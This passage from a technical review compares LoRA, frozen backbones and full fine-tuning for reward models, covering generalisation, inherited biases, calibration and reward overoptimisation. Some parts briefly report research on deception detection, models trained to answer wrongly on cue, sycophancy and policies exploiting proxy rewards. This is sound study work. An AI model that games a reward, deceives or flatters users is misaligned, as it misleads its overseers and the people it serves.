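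Hollinsworth and colleagues had a strong practical reason to use LoRA. Their largest backbone, Llama 3 with 405 billion weights, would need about 6.5 terabytes for full fine-tuning at 16 bytes per weight. With the backbone compressed to 4 bits per weight, they trained it on one machine with eight GPUs. But LoRA at rank 256 trains a smaller share of the weights in larger models. On a square matrix as wide as the hidden state, it trains 25% as many weights as full fine-tuning for the 1-billion-weight Llama and about 3% for the largest. They report that undetected deception falls from 34% to 14% between those two models when the detector catches 99% of lies. If LoRA's shortfall depends on backbone size, it would have affected that trend, though there is no sign that this happened.

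Raising the rank does not always bring LoRA closer to full fine-tuning. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1, 77.3% at rank 32 and 73.1% at rank 64, then collapsed to 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Every rank used the same settings and a single seed. Thinking Machines trained a model of the same size on a related dataset, tuned each rank separately, and found almost identical training curves for all ranks and for full fine-tuning. The collapse therefore probably came from the shared settings, but it shows that a high-rank adapter needs its own tuning before it can replace full fine-tuning.

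Adapters in the policy can also hide differences between rewards. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), fully fine-tuned policies scored 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330 depending on which of three AI-judged rewards they trained on. With rank-32 LoRA, all three scored 0.295. The paper suggests that the adapters lacked capacity, but the LoRA policies also wrote responses two to four times shorter, which could have lowered their scores. Either way, comparing reward models by training LoRA policies on them may miss real differences.

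Adapters and full fine-tuning can produce different models even at equal accuracy. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different singular-value structure. According to Alderete and colleagues' summary, LoRA added new main directions almost at right angles to the pretrained ones, and these directions caused forgetting. Two reward models that agree on familiar pairs could therefore behave differently on unfamiliar ones.

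### The reward head must be trainable

The reward head needs to be trained along with the adapters, but adapter software normally freezes everything except the adapters. If the new head stays frozen at its random vector w, the adapters can still lower the loss by moving hidden states along w, so the training curve may look normal.

Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* warns that the software doesn't save a new classification head unless it is listed in the `modules_to_save` setting. The problem may appear only when someone reloads the model, which then gets a different random head. That head is unrelated to what the adapters learned, so the model's scores are close to meaningless. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* guide therefore recommends `modules_to_save=["score"]` when the backbone is an ordinary language model. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, layers on this list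 train in full alongside the adapters. Rescoring a few hundred test pairs with the reloaded model is a quick way to check that the head was saved.

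## Which choice holds up best when prompts and responses change?

No single choice has held up best across the tests so far. Freezing part of the backbone slightly helped an 8-billion-parameter reward model on unfamiliar data but hurt a 3-billion-parameter one. In the largest study of distribution shift, the best method that only reads a frozen backbone did better than LoRA on average, but only because of two of the fifteen tests. Biases from pretraining remain after LoRA training on tens of thousands of preference pairs, and freezing the backbone probably preserves at least as much of them.

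*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on new prompts, such as news articles instead of Reddit posts, and on responses from a different model. It compared ordinary reward models with implicit ones, which score a response by how much preference training raised its probability under a language model. The two were equally accurate on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, the ordinary reward models were more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons, and the implicit ones were about 3% less accurate on average. Equal accuracy on familiar data therefore doesn't guarantee equal accuracy elsewhere. The study didn't vary how much of the backbone was frozen, and studies that did vary it have mostly mixed prompt shifts with response shifts.

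### Frozen and unfrozen models on unfamiliar data

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, with and without freezing some of the backbone's weights. It tested them on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two benchmarks from other sources. Some of the models score each response separately, as is usual, while the others read both responses together and predict which is better, as Pan's TinyRM does. The table gives accuracy in percent.

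| Backbone | Responses scored | Some weights frozen | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Separately | No | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Separately | Yes | 66.6 | 74.9 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Together | No | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Together | Yes | 65.4 | 82.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Separately | No | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
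| Llama-3.2-3B | Separately | Yes | 63.0 | 70.5 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Together | No | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Together | Yes | 63.7 | 76.8 | 75.4 |

Freezing lowered accuracy on familiar pairs in all four comparisons. On RewardBench, it raised accuracy for both 8B models and lowered it for both 3B models. These differences range from 0.8 to 2.6 points, with standard errors of up to about 1.3 points, so none is convincing alone. The largest difference, a loss of 8.6 points on HHH-Alignment, comes from fewer than 200 test pairs.

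The pattern fits Kumar and colleagues' expectation that freezing helps more under distribution shift when the pretrained features are better, as they probably are in the larger backbone. But two backbones are too few to establish a trend, and these come from different Llama releases. Yang and colleagues' results by data size are too noisy on unfamiliar pairs to resolve the question.

Reward models seem to hold up less well to changes in prompts and responses when the whole backbone is frozen. *Less is Enough* (2026), a paper on synthesising training data, reports that LoRA improved reward models more consistently across RewardBench's categories than training only the head did.

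LoRA doesn't always protect a model on unfamiliar data either. Alderete and colleagues also tested their safety classifiers on prompts from other collections. On their encoder, full fine-tuning scored 69.6% on WildJailbreak, a set that includes adversarially rewritten prompts, and LoRA scored 63.8%. Full fine-tuning also wrongly flagged fewer harmless prompts that look harmful (27% versus 38% for LoRA). If training fewer weights preserved useful features, LoRA should have done better. However, these runs used the conventional learning rates, at which LoRA also trailed on familiar prompts, so the rate may explain the gap on unfamiliar ones.

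Training the decoder to give a reason after its verdict affected accuracy on WildJailbreak more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. In Alderete and colleagues' tests, it raised accuracy from 55.7% to 69.0% with LoRA and from 57.7% to 68.7% with full fine-tuning. An 8-billion-weight model that they prompted but did not train reached 77.7%, although most of the trained classifiers beat it on familiar prompts.

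### The GENIES benchmark

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) introduces 69 distribution shifts, each with one dataset for training a reward model and another for testing it. Most are large changes, such as from Python problems to American history, from easy puzzles to hard ones, or from English to Spanish. The rest each test for a particular mistake. In one, the better response is always shorter in the training data and always longer in the test data.

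Clymer and colleagues selected 15 varied shifts for their benchmark, all ones on which ordinary LoRA training had generalised poorly. They compared seven methods on LLaMA-30B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, with about 650 training examples per shift. They did not include full fine-tuning, so the study mainly compares adapters with methods that read a frozen backbone's existing representations.

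The best of these reading methods was Mass Mean Shift. It uses the outputs of attention heads, the small units that move information between tokens (and have nothing to do with the reward head):

1. Run each training response through the backbone with its prompt, and save every attention head's output at the last token.
2. For each attention head, fit a simple classifier that predicts from its output whether the response was the better one. Keep the 48 heads with the most accurate classifiers.
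3. For each of those 48, subtract the average output for worse responses from the average for better ones. The result is a direction, d.
4. To compare two new responses, subtract one's output from the other's at each of the 48 heads, and average the cosine similarities with d:

score = (1/48) Σ cos(a₁ − a₂, d)

Here a₁ and a₂ are an attention head's outputs for the two responses. A positive score means the first response wins. Mass Mean Shift is therefore close to head-only training, except that it finds its directions by averaging instead of gradient descent and reads from 48 places in the network instead of one.

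In the table of benchmark results, "Familiar" is accuracy on data like the training data. "Gain under shift" is the improvement over a zero-shot baseline that picks the response that is more predictable under the untrained language model. Clymer and colleagues divide this gain by the best accuracy any method reached when trained on the test distribution, so a perfect result would be about 48%.

| Method | What it does | Familiar | Gain under shift | Calibration error |
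|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | Reads 48 attention heads | 86% | 12% | 0.30 |
| Linear Artificial Tomography (better of two prompts) | Reads hidden states in 16 layers | 84% | 9% | 0.29 |
| Contrastive Representation Arithmetic | Compares the backbone's states after "yes" and "no" verdicts | 85% | 9% | 0.29 |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | Uses similar verdicts, without labels | 53% | 4% | – |
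| LoRA | Trains an adapter and a new head | 94% | 4% | 0.37 |
| Few-shot prompting | Puts five examples in the prompt | 61% | 1% | 0.51 |
| Prompt-tuning | Trains vectors added to the input | 84% | −1% | 0.34 |
| Zero-shot baseline | Picks the more predictable response | 55% | 0% | 0.49 |
| Random guessing | – | 50% | −1% | 0.01 |

LoRA was the most accurate method on familiar data, but when the data changed it gained only a third as much as Mass Mean Shift. Prompt-tuning did no better than guessing. Mass Mean Shift reached about 64% of the best achievable accuracy, compared with about 56% for LoRA and 51% for guessing. Even Mass Mean Shift was close to chance or below it on 6 of the 15 shifts.

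Mass Mean Shift leads LoRA on average, but LoRA did better on 8 of the 15 shifts. Without the length shift and a test of sycophancy (going along with the user), the two methods' averages are almost identical, at about 10%. Judging from the figures, LoRA picked the wrong response nearly every time on the length shift, while Mass Mean Shift was right about 60% of the time. Reading the frozen backbone therefore avoided a severe failure but didn't produce a good reward model.

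Clymer and colleagues also put LoRA at a disadvantage by choosing the shifts partly because LoRA had failed on them. Across the large changes of subject, difficulty and format in the full set of 69 shifts, LoRA and Mass Mean Shift each gained 7%. On the shifts that probe for particular mistakes, Mass Mean Shift gained 14% and LoRA 9%. This is reasonable evidence that a frozen backbone helps when the training data reward the wrong feature, but not that it helps under distribution shift in general.

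For the calibration column, Clymer and colleagues sorted predictions into five bins by stated probability, measured the gap in each bin between that probability and the share of correct answers, and took the root mean square of the gaps. The reading methods don't produce probabilities, so the team fitted a curve on training data to convert their scores. LoRA's probabilities came straight from the reward model, so part of its larger error may come from the missing conversion step. A low error also doesn't by itself make a reward model useful, because random guessing has almost no calibration error.

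Adding a few training examples from the new distribution can matter more than the choice of method. When Clymer and colleagues drew 6 of the 650 training examples from the sycophancy test's distribution, LoRA's accuracy on that test rose sharply. But the model kept following the length rule even when a tenth of the training examples contradicted it. A builder who can label a few dozen examples of the new kind of prompt should probably try that before changing how much of the backbone to freeze.

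### Biases that come from pretraining

The LoRA-trained reward models in GENIES often preferred the response with lower perplexity, meaning the one the original language model predicted better. They agreed with the zero-shot baseline on 70% of test pairs but with the correct label on only 66%. Across shifts, their accuracy and the baseline's had a correlation of 0.7.

Generalisation can look better than it is when good answers tend to be predictable text, as they do for questions about American history. A model trained on Python problems scored 84% on those questions, but a model with the same training scored 42% on questions whose instructions asked for a wrong answer. Reward models also preferred disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying.

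It isn't clear that the models learned low perplexity itself as a shortcut. If they had, they should have relied on it more when it worked better on their training data. Clymer and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.2) between the two. They suggest instead that training more readily picks up features that were common in pretraining, but call their evidence for this weak.

A frozen backbone keeps the biases it learned in pretraining along with the knowledge. A new head can give those biases less weight but can't remove them from the features. In GENIES, the methods that leave the backbone unchanged tended to succeed and fail on the same distribution shifts as LoRA, which suggests that they use similar features.

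Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured a bias of this kind in ten leading public reward models, built on either Llama or Gemma. They asked 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score words from a psychological dictionary as answers. Llama-based models ranked words about agency, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about communion, such as "love", lower. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Among the ten highest-scoring words, Gemma-based models had on average five about communion and none about agency, while Llama-based models had 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency.

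The original language models, including the versions without instruction tuning, showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words. To see whether preference training would remove it, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. Runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback suggested that closing most of the gap takes roughly 100,000 pairs. A third backbone, Qwen, still differed from the other two even with that much data.

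A plausible reason is that ordinary preference pairs rarely show whether people rank love above freedom. The reward model still has to score both words, so its scores depend on how pretraining arranged those words in the hidden state.

All these runs used rank-32 LoRA, so they don't show how the bias differs between head-only training, adapters and full fine-tuning. The learning rate was 0.00001, which is low for LoRA, and a higher rate might have removed more of the bias with the same data. The nearest evidence on protecting the backbone comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained reward models on more than 630,000 pairs with an added penalty that keeps the hidden states useful for generating text. Those models still had a large gap between Llama and Gemma. Christian and colleagues think the penalty may have preserved the bias, but they didn't test this.

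Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found a related effect in five reward models, most of them recent. They measured how predictable each response was to one language model compared with a panel of others, which roughly isolates that model's style. This measure's correlation with the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but was between 0.2 and 0.4 for some pairings of reward model and language model. Style therefore explains little of the reward overall, but it could matter when the policy writes in a style that the reward model favours.

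### Probes on fine-tuned models

Another way to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning is to measure how well each preserves knowledge that a linear probe can read. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to answer questions correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and to make systematic errors when it was "Bob". They then trained probes on hidden states from easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested whether the probes could tell true from false on hard questions with "Bob".

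They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one, and reported how much of a gap each probe closed:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Logistic-regression probes recovered 0.68 of the gap between floor and ceiling in LoRA-trained models and 0.63 in fully fine-tuned ones. The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. Averaged over all probing methods, recovery was 0.56 with LoRA and 0.53 with full fine-tuning, though Contrast-Consistent Search did better on the fully fine-tuned models.

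The advantage is smaller than it looks because the gap is only about 0.35 wide. Using the formula, the two logistic-regression results convert to AUROCs of about 0.76 and 0.75. The evidence is also indirect for reward models. Mallen and colleagues trained their models to answer questions, sometimes wrongly, and attached the probes afterwards, whereas a reward model's head and adapter learn together from preferences. The result is consistent with LoRA disturbing existing knowledge slightly less, but it doesn't show that a LoRA reward model ranks unfamiliar responses better.

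The choice of layer had a clearer effect. Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth in Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's wrong answers. The best layer for a head on a frozen backbone may therefore depend on whether the test data is familiar.

### Retraining only the head or one block

Research on image recognition suggests training a small part of a network in response to a particular shift. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied networks that had learned a misleading cue, such as recognising water birds by the water behind them. The networks' features often still described the bird, so retraining only the last layer on balanced data, with each kind of bird on each background, corrected much of the problem.

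The equivalent for a reward model would be a set of pairs in which the longer response wins exactly half the time. Length alone can't predict the winner in such a set, so a head retrained on it should be less likely to reward length.

*Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee et al., 2022) found that the best block of layers to train depends on what has changed. Training the early layers worked best for blurred or noisy images, while training the last layers worked best when the relation between features and labels had changed. By analogy, a reward model might need changes in its lower layers for a new language and only in its head for a new group of labelers. Neither idea seems to have been tested directly on reward models.

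*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) reviews earlier remedies for length bias. These include length-balanced preference pairs and ODIN, which splits the reward into a quality part and a length part, then drops the length part when training the policy. These remedies apply during reward model training, so they don't show whether retraining the head alone would be enough.

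Fein and colleagues come closest to a test. They left their five reward models' weights alone and edited the last hidden state h. For length, they collected correct solutions to school mathematics problems, had a language model write a longer version of each, and averaged the difference in hidden states between long and short versions. Scaled to length 1, this gives a direction p, which they removed before the reward head:

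h_new = h − (p·h)p

With a linear head w, this is the same as keeping h and replacing the head:

w·h_new = (w − (w·p)p)·h

The edit is therefore equivalent to a small change in the reward head on a frozen backbone. In an older reward model built on DeBERTa, the edit cut the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07, even though p came only from mathematics problems. Several newer models had the opposite fault and penalised long correct answers, and the edit reduced that penalty too. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

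The same approach also reduced biases about hedged answers and, in some models, about the order of answer options. It didn't work for sycophancy. On questions that the reward models could otherwise answer, they preferred a wrong answer suggested by the user 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also made them less likely to accept users' correct suggestions. These models apparently represent agreement with the user and correctness along overlapping directions, so separating the two probably requires a more flexible head or training the backbone on pairs in which the user is wrong.

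## How does the choice affect calibration?

No published study seems to compare the calibration of reward models that differ only in how much of the backbone is trained. The nearest evidence, from classifiers, models that answer multiple-choice questions, and reward models with added uncertainty estimates, doesn't consistently favour any one choice. Fitting a single number after training can correct much of the overconfidence, at least on prompts and responses like those in the training data.

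### Computing calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts test pairs into bins by the model's confidence in the response it prefers. In each bin, the tester compares the average confidence with the share of pairs the model got right, then averages the differences:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of pairs in bin b, and n is the total. Most studies use 10 or 15 bins of equal width. The table shows an invented example with 100 pairs and three bins.

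| Score gap | Pairs | Correct | Confidence | Confidence after doubling all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 45 | 27 (60%) | 60% | 69% |
| 1.0 | 30 | 22 (73%) | 73% | 88% |
| 2.0 | 25 | 22 (88%) | 88% | 98% |

At first, confidence matches accuracy in every bin and the ECE is close to zero. Doubling the scores raises the ECE to 0.45 × 0.09 + 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.11, but the model still orders 71 of the 100 pairs correctly. In practice, more accurate models are often better calibrated, but not always. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found an imperfect correlation between accuracy and calibration among reward models on RewardBench 2.

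Preference datasets usually list the labelled winner first. If the tester bins pairs by the probability the model assigns to the winner, every pair has the same label, so comparing the probabilities with the labels is meaningless. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, avoids this by counting each pair twice, once in each order.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) relies on measures such as the Brier score because random guessing also gets a low ECE. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. The model in the table scores 0.19 before doubling and 0.21 after.

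### Correcting confidence with one number

Temperature scaling divides every score gap by a constant T:

p = σ((r_A − r_B) / T)

In the example, T = 2 would exactly undo the doubling. Rastogi and Saravia (2026), in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, describe the procedure for decision models, which read a text and give a probability for each listed answer to a question about it:

1. Set aside labelled examples, and use them neither for training nor for the reported results.
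2. Run the finished model on them and save its raw scores.
3. Find the T that gives the lowest loss on these examples.
4. Divide all later scores by T.

The correction from temperature scaling can be large. For general-purpose language models used as content moderators, *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that the best temperature T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At T = 9, a confidence of 99% drops to about 62%. A difference in raw ECE between a frozen and a fully trained reward model may therefore reflect only the scale of their scores. A study should report calibration before and after scaling, because a builder can ignore any difference that scaling removes.

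One temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. In *BALAR* (2026), a study of AI agents that ask questions before answering, the fitted temperatures were all above 1 on one dataset and all below 1 on another. Rastogi and Saravia's temperature-scaled models had an ECE of 0.033 to 0.034 on familiar sources but 0.057 to 0.077 on new ones. These models all had LoRA-trained backbones, and their heads added between zero and 27 million weights, so head size hardly affected calibration on familiar data.

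Some applications need the probability that a single response is good, rather than the probability that it beats another. The Bradley-Terry loss fixes only score differences, so the builder also has to fit an offset, which Platt scaling does with p = σ(a·r + b). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that the same score can mean different things for a coding question and a creative-writing prompt, and that the fit goes out of date as the policy changes. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a and b for a decision model on 1,024 labelled mathematics answers. On problems that the policy mostly failed, the model then gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were.

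### Two routes to overconfidence

Full fine-tuning can lengthen both the head w and the difference between the hidden states in the score gap w·(h_chosen − h_rejected). If each becomes 1.5 times as long, the gap becomes 2.25 times as large, and a confidence of 73% becomes 90%. Widening the gap keeps lowering the loss on memorised pairs, even when their labels are wrong. The larger head also scores new pairs, so the model becomes more confident on them without becoming more accurate. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed on about 73% of pairs, so an average confidence of 90% on such data would be far too high.

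A reward model can still become overconfident when its backbone is frozen. Suppose the differences in hidden states between the two responses in each training pair are linearly independent, which requires at least as many hidden dimensions as pairs. A linear head can then score every labelled winner exactly 1 higher than the loser, whatever the labels are. Multiplying the head's weights by 5 cuts the loss per pair from 0.31 to 0.007, and multiplying them by 10 cuts it to 0.00005. No finite weights minimise the loss, so they keep growing during training, though more and more slowly.

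Yao and colleagues' smallest experiment, with 800 pairs and 2,048 features, was in this range. The frozen model in *OR Else* had as many features but ten times as many pairs, and it was far from separating its data. A penalty on the size of the head's weights stops the growth. The linear head in *RewardUQ*, for example, adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Stopping training early also helps.

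Temperature scaling can reduce overconfidence from either source, but only if the builder fits the temperature T on held-out pairs. If the model ranks every training pair correctly, lowering T always lowers the loss on those pairs, so fitting T on them would make the model more confident.

### When prompts or responses change

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested how distribution shift affects the calibration of a public DeBERTa reward model. They started with pairs of English summaries that people had compared, then machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish. The table averages the results across the three languages.

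| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Translating the responses did much more harm than translating the prompts. If the model was overconfident in every bin, adding the ECE to the accuracy gives its average confidence. By that calculation, translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points but confidence by only about 1 point, from 87% to 86%. A temperature fitted on the English pairs would correct most of the original overconfidence but would probably leave the model five or six points too confident on translated responses.

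LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. When they changed a few words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, as it did with translation. When they changed most of the words, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on the original text. This improvement isn't very impressive, because people's original preferences may no longer apply to text that garbled, and a model can then be well calibrated simply by having low confidence.

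The study used one finished reward model, so, like the GENIES calibration figures, it doesn't settle whether freezing helps.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

*LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) reports calibration for both methods in unusual detail. Li and Wagle trained decision models, not reward models. A decision model picks among numbered answers using the language model's existing output layer, and it learns from correct answers instead of preferences. They also varied the strength of a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions. The table shows results without temperature scaling on the 231 public questions of JevBench, a test for decision models.

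| Backbone | Penalty strength | Accuracy, full | Accuracy, LoRA | ECE, full | ECE, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 80.1% | 84.0% | 0.070 | 0.050 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.1 | 79.7% | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.01 | 79.7% | 79.2% | 0.091 | 0.081 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 79.7% | 82.3% | 0.084 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.118 | 0.159 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.1 | 58.4% | 58.9% | 0.121 | 0.150 |
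| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.01 | 57.1% | 61.0% | 0.144 | 0.121 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0 | 59.3% | 59.7% | 0.141 | 0.165 |

Without any training, the larger backbone, a 4B model, had an accuracy of 81.4% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.057. The best LoRA version improved on both figures and was 3.9 points more accurate than full fine-tuning. LoRA also had the lower ECE on this backbone at all four penalty strengths. On the smaller backbone, full fine-tuning had the lower ECE at three of the four strengths, and both methods greatly reduced ECE from the untrained model's 0.278.

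The ECE differences on the 4B model are too small to mean much. With 231 questions in 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of about 0.05 by chance if half its answers fell in the top bin and the rest were spread evenly over nine others. LoRA's accuracy lead is better supported, since LoRA was right on ten of the eleven questions that only one method got right. Still, Li and Wagle trained each version with a single seed, and on this backbone they used a learning rate fifty times as high for LoRA as for full fine-tuning.

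The training data and schedule affected calibration more than the choice of how much to freeze. When Li and Wagle fully fine-tuned the 4B model on 95,461 examples, mostly about classifying what users want, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose to 0.134 and its average confidence in wrong answers rose from 60% to 73%. A run on 3,000 of these examples gave an ECE of 0.092. During the longer run, loss kept falling on held-out examples similar to the training data, so a builder watching only that loss would have missed the worse calibration.

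Results for text classifiers are just as mixed:

- *HypeLoRA* (2026) compared the two methods on RoBERTa-large. LoRA was better calibrated on two language-understanding tasks, and full fine-tuning had the lower ECE on two others.
- *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) found no significant difference on hate-speech data with 7-billion-weight models, although LoRA's predictions clustered near 0 and 1.
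- *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.018 for full fine-tuning and about 0.15 for LoRA, from one seed on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The fully trained model was also much more confident, at 96% on average against 80% for rank-16 LoRA. High confidence is not overconfidence if the model is usually right.

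### Uncertainty from heads and adapters

A confidence near 50% can mean that people would disagree about which of two responses is better, or that the model had too little training data to predict their preference. Temperature scaling can't distinguish these cases, but uncertainty methods are designed to, by estimating how much each score might change with different training data.

The number of trainable weights determines which calibration methods are practical. A standard Bayesian approach needs a matrix with one row and one column per trainable weight. A linear head with 4,096 weights needs 16.8 million entries, which are easy to store. A LoRA adapter with 22 million weights needs about 500 trillion, so builders have to approximate the matrix.

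For a linear head on a frozen backbone, *RewardUQ* computes the uncertainty u of a response from its hidden state h:

u = √(hᵀH⁻¹h), with H = λI + Σ (h_chosen − h_rejected)(h_chosen − h_rejected)ᵀ

The sum runs over the training pairs, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose the hidden state records only correctness and clarity, λ is 1, and the two responses in each of 99 training pairs differ by one unit in correctness and are equal in clarity. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A response with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1, because the data contain no evidence about clarity. But the method can't detect that a response is unusual in some way if the frozen features don't record the difference.

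*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to LoRA weights. After ordinary training, the method treats the adapter's weights as the mean of a Gaussian distribution. The curvature of the loss sets the distribution's width, which is narrower for weights that the data determine well. The variance of a response's score is then gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter weights and Σ is the distribution's covariance matrix. To make this feasible, the method approximates the curvature matrix using much smaller matrices, as described in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026).

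The central score stays the same, but averaging over the distribution moves the preference probability towards 50%. A score gap of 2 normally gives 88% confidence, but this falls to about 78% if the gap has a standard deviation of 2. The effect is like a temperature that varies from pair to pair, which could help where a single temperature fails. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues tested the method on selecting responses, not on calibration. Outside reward modelling, *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) had the highest accuracy and lowest ECE of the methods compared on a small commonsense dataset where fine-tuned models tend to be overconfident.

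Another option is to train several small networks, or heads, on the same frozen features and use their disagreement as the uncertainty. *RewardUQ* trains 20 heads this way and adds a penalty that keeps their scores centred on zero. Without the penalty, one head might score a pair of responses 1 and 0 while another scores them 11 and 10. These heads agree completely about the preference, but their scores for each response have a standard deviation of about 7. All the heads are also limited by what the frozen features capture, whereas separately trained LoRA adapters can learn different features.

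*RewardUQ* is the closest to a direct comparison within reward models. It tested the 20 heads, the Bayesian linear head, a group of eight LoRA adapters, and a fully fine-tuned policy used as an implicit reward model. When trained from Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B and tested on RewardBench, all four had an ECE below 0.1. The results are similar partly because the team excluded settings with an ECE above 0.05 on validation data before choosing each method's settings. The study also didn't test an ordinary single reward model trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning.

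The methods differed more on a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. Starting from ordinary Qwen3 models, the two frozen-backbone methods did worse than the two that trained the backbone. The frozen-backbone methods did much better when they started from Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of Qwen3 reward models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The Bayesian linear head then did best in most settings. A frozen backbone's uncertainty estimates, like its accuracy, therefore seem to depend on whether its features already suit the task.

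## Does the choice make a reward model easier to exploit?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would involve training reward models that differ only in how much of the backbone can change, optimising a policy against each one, and tracking how good the responses really are. The closest evidence comes from reward models whose backbones are constrained in some way during training, from ensembles, and from heads that keep training alongside the policy. This evidence suggests that constraining the backbone makes a reward model harder to exploit, but it gives little reason to freeze the backbone completely.

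### Proxy and gold rewards

A test of exploitation needs a measure of true quality at every stage of optimisation, and human judges are too slow and expensive for that. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in their place. Many later studies follow their design:

1. A gold reward model scores pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair counts as the winner.
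2. Researchers train another reward model, usually a smaller one, on these labels. This is the proxy.
3. Best-of-n sampling or a policy in training optimises the proxy's score.
4. The gold model scores the resulting responses, which shows whether overoptimisation has begun.

Researchers usually plot both scores against the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised responses have moved from what the original policy would write. For best-of-n, a formula gives this distance, provided no two responses tie:

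KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural. A response at the top of the proxy's ranking becomes n times as likely, which gives the log n term. Most selected responses rank slightly lower, and subtracting (n − 1)/n corrects for that. With n = 405, log n is 6.00 and 404/405 is just under 1, so the distance is about 5.0. With n = 1, the distance is zero. Each further unit of distance takes about 2.7 times as many samples, so a distance of 6 needs about 1,100.

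In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and later declined. Reinforcement learning needed a larger divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the responses and to overoptimise, so the same divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation for the two methods.

The gold model also makes errors, and a proxy with similar pretraining may share them. Exploiting a shared error raises both scores, so the experiment can't detect it.

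### How much optimisation the data can support

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the best achievable gold reward depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion weights, and their proxies were Qwen3 backbones with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained every weight of each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, enough for best-of-n to reach a KL divergence of 8, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

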